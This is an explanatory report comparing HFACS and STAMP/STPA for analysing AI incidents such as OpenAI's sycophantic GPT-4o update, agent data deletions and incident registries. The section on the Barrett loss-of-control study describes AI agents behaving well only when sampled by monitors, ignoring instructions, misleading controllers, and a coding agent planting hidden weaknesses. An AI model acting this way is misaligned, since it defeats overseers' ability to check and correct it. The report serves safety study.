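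The rudder pedals in a flight simulator at an Austrian university kept breaking, although identical pedals in real aircraft did not. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly when it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce this movement. Without that feedback, pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Someone who examined only the pedals or only the pilots could miss this interaction, and might strengthen the pedals or retrain the pilots instead. An HFACS coder could reasonably record a skill-based error and a technological environment problem, but neither code would show that the missing movement caused the heavy braking.

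The GPT-4o update also breaks these conditions, because OpenAI thought that each change looked beneficial alone and that the combination caused the sycophancy.

Of the 43 HFACS studies that Hulme and colleagues reviewed, 26 modelled relationships between errors or categories, mostly with statistics. Such an analysis can show that poor supervision and violations tend to appear in the same accidents, which is useful to a safety agency, but not how one led to the other in a particular accident. It also has trouble with feedback loops, because influence in HFACS runs down from the organisation to the operator, while in a loop it runs both ways. For example, users' ratings influenced GPT-4o's training, and users then rated the answers that this training had produced.

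Specialists disagree about how fundamentally the methods differ. Hulme and colleagues count HFACS as a "systems thinking" method alongside CAST, while Leveson and Thomas count it among the methods that STAMP should replace.

### Layers that fail together

The Swiss cheese picture is reassuring because several imperfect layers seem to add up to a strong defence. Suppose that three layers each fail to stop a hazard 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

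0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that some shared cause defeats all three layers on 2% of occasions, and that each layer still fails 10% of the time overall. On the other 98% of occasions, each layer must then fail at a rate q such that

0.02 + 0.98q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.082.

If the layers are independent on those occasions, the chance that all three fail is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205, or about 2%.

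Out of 10,000 hazards, about 205 would get through instead of 10, roughly twenty times as many. Testing each layer separately would give the same 10% failure rate in both situations, so only testing the layers together could reveal the difference.

| Defence | Chance that every layer fails |
| --- | --- |
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Four independent layers | 0.01% |
| Three layers with a 2% shared cause | 2.05% |
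| Four layers with a 2% shared cause | 2.00% |
| Three layers with the shared cause reduced to 1% | 1.07% |

When a shared cause can defeat every layer of protection, adding a fourth layer hardly helps, while making that cause half as likely roughly halves the risk. A company that uses one copy of a model to check another should therefore look for weaknesses the copies share before it adds a third.

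The calculation shows that multiplying the failure rates of layers without checking that the layers fail independently is a mistake. This problem affects HFACS less, because HFACS coders do not calculate joint probabilities. But they give each weakness its own code and have no standard way to record that several weaknesses had one source.

### The GPT-4o update as a control loop

OpenAI did not use STAMP to describe the GPT-4o update, but its account is detailed enough for an outsider to identify two control loops. In the training loop, the controller is the training procedure, which adjusts the model's weights, and the feedback is a set of reward scores that included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the release loop, the controller is the group at OpenAI that approves updates. The group can release an update, hold it back, limit access to it or withdraw it. Its feedback came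 from OpenAI's evaluations, expert testers and the A/B test.

Both loops used user approval as feedback, and it was misleading, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the A/B test because of that fault. That result supported a faulty process model, in which the version users preferred was the better one. The expert testers' doubts were a different kind of feedback, but the people deciding on the release gave more weight to the metrics.

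The table sorts the decisions by type of unsafe control action and adds the nearest HFACS code.

| Type | Decision in the GPT-4o case | Nearest HFACS code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed action not provided | OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before release | Operational process |
| Dangerous action provided | OpenAI approved the release of a model that flattered users | Planned inappropriate operation |
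| Wrong time | OpenAI changed the system prompt only after the update had reached everyone | None, because HFACS does not classify the response |
| Stopped too soon | OpenAI lifted the limits on access within two days, before it had seen the model in wide use | Operational process |

The HFACS codes alone show that OpenAI's procedures were weak and that somebody made a bad release decision. The control analysis shows how the two are connected and makes the remedy more specific. OpenAI needs a measure of sycophancy that does not depend on whether users like the answers, and a bad result on that measure has to be able to stop a release. The company's promise to block launches over behaviour problems changes the rule for deciding, which is the control algorithm, but that rule can work only if the feedback reveals the problem.

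This comparison somewhat favours the control method. OpenAI had already explained that the changes interacted and that its tests had missed the result, so drawing the control loops mostly reorganises OpenAI's own diagnosis. It is unknown whether an STPA team would have found the problem before release, although OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and an analyst might have asked when a good A/B result would be misleading. The diagram also adds no evidence that HFACS coders lack, and the loops above the release team, including those for executives and regulators, stay almost empty.

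### What analysts have found with STPA

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and used the experience to write a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). For each system they drew three control diagrams covering different parts of its development and use.

| System | Type of model | A possible loss | An unsafe control action |
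| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning of sepsis in preterm infants, in the Netherlands | Linear regression | Death or injury of an infant | The data team includes variables that already reveal doctors' suspicions of sepsis |
| Automatic insulin doses for people with diabetes, in Canada | Reinforcement learning | Loss of comfort and autonomy | The pump does not release enough insulin |
| Image generation for artists' storyboards | Text-to-image model | Loss of creativity or diversity | The developers choose a bad threshold for the safety filter |

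The sepsis example shows why an analyst needs to know how people will use a model. A model trained on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis could score well on past records but give them no early warning.

Rismani and colleagues listed 14 losses across the three systems. Only two concerned death or injury, while seven concerned performance, including lost time, money and reputation, and five were what they call sociotechnical harms, such as lost privacy. They sorted unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication between people or teams. Unlike the four types in the handbook, these categories describe where the problem came from.

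Missing feedback between teams came up in all three systems. Developers of image models, for example, often use data that another group collected earlier and have no channel for reporting problems to that group. In one diagram, a responsible-AI analyst passed safety requirements to a product manager, who passed them to data scientists, but the analyst got no feedback from the data scientists. After an accident, an HFACS coder could classify this gap as an operational process failure, but the control diagram shows it beforehand.

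The results are suggestions about what could go wrong, as Rismani and colleagues did not analyse any accident. They also did not carry out an FMEA of the same systems to see which method found more. They tested an early draft of the guideline with four graduate students. They warn that two agents who influence each other or decide together are hard to represent in a diagram of control and feedback.

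*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines how people could lose the ability to direct or stop an advanced AI system. It analyzes one simple loop, in which a human controls a system that contains an AI, and lists what could go wrong in each part.

| Part of the loop | Examples of what could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
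| The human's rules for deciding | Safety limits are missing or relaxed too soon; people depend on the AI too much to switch it off; the AI acts faster than they can respond |
| The human's process model | The AI has learned a different goal from the intended one; it behaves well only in tests; people overestimate or underestimate its abilities |
| The controlled system | The AI ignores instructions that conflict with its goals, or thinks that obeying would be unsafe |
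| The channels for commands and feedback | The AI treats the real controller as an impostor; updates arrive late; the AI supplies misleading information |

Barrett and colleagues then tried the list on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged messages. In one scenario, the agent predicts which messages they will sample and behaves well only on those. In another, its training has made it value privacy so highly that it does not flag messages that would identify people. In a more ordinary scenario, somebody adds a keyword to the agent's instructions and its overall accuracy falls.

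They report that the list was straightforward to apply, but they were testing their own list on a case they had invented. They mention that Simon Mylius earlier applied STPA to another hypothetical scenario, in which an AI coding agent inserts hidden weaknesses into software. Their study leaves out managers, regulators, model development and interactions between several AI systems. Those omissions matter for explaining incidents, since the GPT-4o fault arose during development and managers made the release decision.

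The example also shows how easily analysts can misapply the method. Barrett and colleagues list an unsafe action in which a controller "believes the AI agent is safe" and puts it back into service. Leveson and Thomas advise against including a belief in this step, because it is a possible cause of the unsafe action and belongs in the next step. Under their advice, the unsafe action would be that the controller ends the shutdown while the agent still misses threats. The analyst would then have to consider every reason the controller might do so, including pressure to restore the service.

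Neither study provides evidence on how well these methods explain real AI incidents. The closest test compared eight methods on the Tempe crash. CAST revealed failures at every level, but the researchers recommended AcciMap.

### What levels do better

HFACS's defenders have a strong practical argument. The method is easy to explain with a single list, and six flight instructors needed only about 16 hours of training before they used it to code 1,020 accidents. Hulme and colleagues found 73 studies that had applied one of four accident analysis methods between 1990 and July 2018, of which 43 used HFACS and six used CAST. This wider use gives later analysts more results to compare with their own, though it doesn't show that HFACS is accurate.

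Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, for much less time and money. They cite presentations at MIT workshops on STAMP and are promoting their own method, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Rismani and colleagues, who favour STPA, say that it needs adequate expertise and time. For the insulin system, the lead researcher held monthly meetings with two specialists. For the image generator, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15. Practitioners in the earlier interviews on FMEA and STPA also expected STPA to require more training.

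Comparing incidents is harder because a control diagram describes one system in its own terms, so two diagrams may share no boxes. AcciMap has the same weakness, and 17 of the 20 AcciMap studies that Hulme and colleagues reviewed covered a single accident. The other three combined 27, 226 and 1,014 incidents, so causes can be counted across incidents if somebody first sorts the descriptions into common factors. That sorting requires a list of categories, which HFACS supplies from the start.

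CAST has some general categories that analysts could count, such as inadequate feedback, but a count of that category would combine problems that need different remedies. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's software did not alert the driver when it delayed braking, and managers rarely looked at the video of their drivers. In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's A/B test measured the wrong thing. Analysts could also record which controller lacked the information and which decision depended on it, but the totals would be comparable only if they all drew the control loops in the same way.

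## Is there enough evidence to code AI incidents this way, and do coders agree?

Analysts can add up HFACS codes across hundreds of incidents, which they can't easily do with control diagrams. But the totals mean little unless different coders give the same cause the same code. Researchers have tested this agreement on accidents in aviation and other industries, but such tests are scarce for AI incidents, where coders also have much less evidence.

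### How far HFACS coders agree

Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 safety professionals recruited from two-day HFACS workshops to classify 95 short statements of cause from real accident reports, five for each of the 19 categories. In one, a fishing captain carries on despite forecasts of severe weather. The coders repeated the exercise after two weeks, and agreed slightly better with their own earlier answers than with one another. The researchers, who included HFACS developers Shappell and Wiegmann, judged the system reliable.

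Ergai (2013), in a dissertation with the same title, gives figures for the 59 coders who classified the statements twice.

| Agreement with own earlier answers | Same level (4 options) | Same category (19 options) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average percentage | 90.2% | 78.5% |
| Least consistent coder | 76.8% | 56.8% |
| Most consistent coder | 100% | 98.9% |
| Average Krippendorff's alpha | 0.87 | 0.77 |

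The percentages flatter the coders, because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff considers values of 0.8 or more reliable and values from 0.667 to 0.8 sufficient only for tentative conclusions.

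The table's alphas are easy to reproduce. There were five statements per category, so two coders who guessed in those proportions would choose the same level about 27% of the time and the same category about 5% of the time. Expected disagreement is therefore about 73% for levels and 95% for categories, which gives

levels: 1 − 0.098 ÷ 0.726 ≈ 0.87

categories: 1 − 0.216 ÷ 0.947 ≈ 0.77.

By the guideline, HFACS levels are reliable and its categories are usable with caution.

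Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare codes. Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and each finds a "failure to correct a known problem" in five, with no overlap. They agree on 90 of the 100 incidents, yet alpha is about −0.05, slightly worse than guessing. Supervisory codes were rare in the count of US commercial accidents, so a high percentage of agreement on them would be very weak evidence of reliability. Similarly, when raters applied the military version's nano-codes to two mishap scenarios, they agreed reasonably well about the codes that did not apply, but not about the codes that at least half of them thought did apply.

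Coders agree less on fine categories than on broad ones because fine categories have more boundaries to disagree about. On average, Ergai's coders changed the category of about 22% of the statements after two weeks but the level of only about 10%. More than half of the category changes therefore stayed within the same level, for example from decision error to skill-based error, and are not visible when an analyst compares only levels.

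Skill-based error, decision error, inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operation and supervisory violation all fell below the minimum for reliability, both within and between coders. Coders repeated their earlier answer for only 63% of the statements they had first coded as decision errors, compared with 88% of those they had coded as physical environment. The low reliability is a particular problem for AI incidents, because these five categories include the main candidates for coding the Replit deletion and OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update.

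Ergai's test was also easier than real coding. She rewrote statements that had confused people in a pilot study, and she gave the coders causes she had already extracted from the reports. An analyst who starts from a whole report also has to decide what the causes were. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) reports low consensus in a test at a small military air traffic control organisation, with one group of controllers and one of human factors specialists.

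### What AI coders have to read

Most of what an aviation coder reads comes from professional investigators, who can examine the vehicle and the company's records, as the NTSB did after the Tempe crash. AI incident databases have no investigators and rely mainly on press coverage.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, with 4,743 reports. Some incidents had a single report and one had 58. Since 2023 the database's editors have marked reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident, hoping to get details that journalists lack. Only 48 incidents had such a response, and a response need not explain what went wrong. The database's founders, inspired by aviation, wanted engineers to learn from one another's technical failures. Richards and colleagues accept that the database does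 not achieve this, and think it is more useful as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers react.

They mention one exception. Macrae drew 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, from reports on the Tempe crash. He could do this because official investigators had published their findings.

The few company responses may also be a biased sample. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get fuller responses, such as a formal investigation, than individual users do. If so, coders will be able to fill in the upper levels of HFACS mainly for incidents that harmed organisations.

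### Inferring causes from news reports

Pittaras and McGregor deal with the lack of evidence by having coders label each entry "known" or "potential". In their first batch of 41 incidents, 48.7% of the labels were known. The share is probably lower for causes, because the labels also cover the system's goal, which is nearly always clear. Goals made up about a sixth of the labels, so if every goal was known, only about 39% of the labels for methods and causes of failure were known.

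Pittaras and McGregor's method also risks circularity. A coder with little evidence looks up earlier incidents with a similar goal and uses their labels as a guide. This is reasonable for one incident, but a wrong guess about an early chatbot could spread to later incidents and look like a pattern. They reduce the risk by linking each label to a passage in the reports and to the coder's reasons, so that others can check it.

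The two vehicle accidents that Ezell and colleagues use as an example come from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), by the database's editors, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues. In one, a Tesla's sudden braking allegedly caused a pile-up in a tunnel. The editors describe the other as a misread stop sign, but the database entry they cite concerns Tesla's Autopilot mistaking the Moon for a yellow traffic light. The causes clearly differ, but press reports of crashes like these often lack the technical detail needed to tell them apart. The stop sign error also shows how easily a cause can change in the retelling, even among people who know the records well.

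Some of the missing facts will never be recovered. Paeth and colleagues note that a company may not have logged the relevant inputs, that logs can be lost or destroyed, and that customers may have altered the system. They expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report. They also found that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement among people coding the harm in each incident but did not eliminate it, partly because coders have different cultural and personal experiences.

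Even perfect agreement between coders would not prove their codes right, because two coders who read the same mistaken article can choose the same wrong cause.

### A registry that records what is unknown

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, September 2026) describes a catalogue built specifically for AI agent incidents. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. Each record needs a source and a verbatim quotation that supports it.

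The registry separates several things that other databases often mix. It records whether anyone suffered real harm or researchers only demonstrated a weakness, so the Replit deletion counts as harm and EchoLeak does not. It also records how the event started, what safeguards existed, and the AI's causal role:

| Causal role | Records | With real harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 |
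| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 |
| A person acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 |
| The AI only produced a response | 2 | 0 |

This question is much simpler than any a coder must answer to apply HFACS, but Kumar and colleagues still marked the answer as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter.

Most records contain little evidence about other causes. The sources do not mention safeguards in 390 of the 487 cases, and the registry has no usable information on tool access for any of them. An analyst therefore could not use it to count incidents caused by excessive permissions, which were central to the PocketOS deletion and the Amazon outage. Kumar and colleagues also describe no fields for supervision or management decisions.

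Their rule for missing information would improve HFACS. When a source doesn't mention a safeguard, they record "unknown" rather than recording that there was none. HFACS coders could likewise mark every category as present, absent or unknown, which would have made the low supervisory counts for US commercial flying easier to interpret. For most incidents coded from press reports, the categories at the supervision and organisation levels would then mostly be marked unknown.

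Counts from the registry also reflect who publishes. One research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Real harm occurred in 24% of those records, or 40% without the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating any of their figures as failure rates. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

The registry does not show whether coders agree. One person made or decided the initial labels, and a second checked all 487 records with those labels in view. This check can catch mistakes, but the second person may have accepted doubtful labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement statistic. A proper test would have two people code the same records independently, as Ergai's coders did.

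### The records that could establish a cause

Ezell and colleagues list the information an investigator needs for each of their three groups of causes. The table condenses their list and adds who usually holds each item.

| Information | Causes it helps to identify | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompts and logs of the scaffolding | System factors | Developer or deployer |
| User prompts and material the agent read, such as web pages | Contextual factors | Developer or deployer; the user may have copies |
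| Reasoning traces, responses, actions and timestamps | All three groups | Developer or deployer; the user may see some of it |
| Technical documentation, records of changes, and the scaffolding code | System factors | Developer; some documentation is public |
| Exact model version and settings, and access to the model | All three groups, mainly by rerunning the incident | Developer, and the deployer for its own settings |
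| Tools: versions, permissions, errors, and their state at the time | Contextual factors | Often public for manuals; otherwise the developer, deployer or tool supplier, and the user for accounts and installed software |

Cognitive errors are the hardest to establish because only the evidence in the third and fifth rows bears on them, and outsiders are least likely to see that evidence in full. Almost everything in a press report comes from users, who can supply screenshots and their own prompts but not the model's complete input.

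Developers may also delete logs before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years after a detected breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep full logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation begins, and store logs longer where agents handle riskier tasks, such as financial decisions. Keeping logs longer puts users' privacy at risk because the logs contain personal information, so they suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and showing complete ones only to investigators.

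With these records, an analyst could code an agent's act and its preconditions about as well as investigators coded the Tempe crash, and could also rerun the model. To code the upper levels, investigators would still need interviews and internal correspondence, which the NTSB can seek after a transport accident.

### Using language models to code causes

People cannot read every report, so some researchers have turned to language models. Mylius (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, proposed and demonstrated a method that uses a model to infer possible causes from incident reports. He wanted to combine the results across many incidents to help developers decide which risks to tackle first. He did the project in four weeks for an AI alignment course and stressed that users should keep the method's shortcomings in mind.

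In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), he describes using a similar tool to classify the entire AI Incident Database, this time by type of risk and severity of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) argues for automation on the grounds that human review becomes impractical as reports accumulate.

A model can code incidents at scale, but it cannot recover a fact that the article omits. It may also supply a plausible cause where the article gives none, which is worse than leaving the cause blank. In aviation, where reports contain far more detail, Ahmadi and colleagues' small model seldom gave the exact set of HFACS codes, although newer and larger models may do much better. A model that gives the same answer every time would have an alpha of 1 with itself, even if every answer were wrong. A better test would be to give a model only the early press coverage of accidents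 that official investigators later explained, and compare its causes with theirs.

### What companies must report

Better evidence will probably have to come from companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that only China, the European Union, California and South Korea required reports of incidents with general-purpose AI as of November 2025.

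The EU's rules come closest to asking for an analysis of causes. Developers can voluntarily sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Ezell and colleagues quoted the code's third draft, which called for the "chain of events" behind a serious incident and a "root cause analysis". They noted that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what evidence to use.

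The final Code, published in July 2025, keeps both requirements. The root cause analysis has to describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. This information overlaps heavily with Ezell and colleagues' system and contextual factors. The Code does not clearly require a company to explain staffing, deadlines or who approved a release, so a company could comply and still leave the top two levels of HFACS empty.

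Signatories send these reports to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Outside researchers can code them only if someone publishes them. So far, the detailed accounts available to researchers have been ones that companies chose to release, such as OpenAI's posts on the GPT-4o update and its technical report on the Hugging Face attack.

A stricter duty could lead people and firms to disclose less. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and concluded that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine have reason to keep quiet. Some firms deliberately keep fewer records in case a court asks for them. HFACS codes make the conflict between learning and accountability worse, since a finding of "supervisory violation" in a company's own report would help anyone suing it.

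Aviation separates incident reporting from enforcement. The FAA regulates the airlines, but NASA runs the main voluntary reporting scheme and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975, many of them about events that harmed nobody. US railways copied it, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim think AI developers may be just as hard to persuade, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models.
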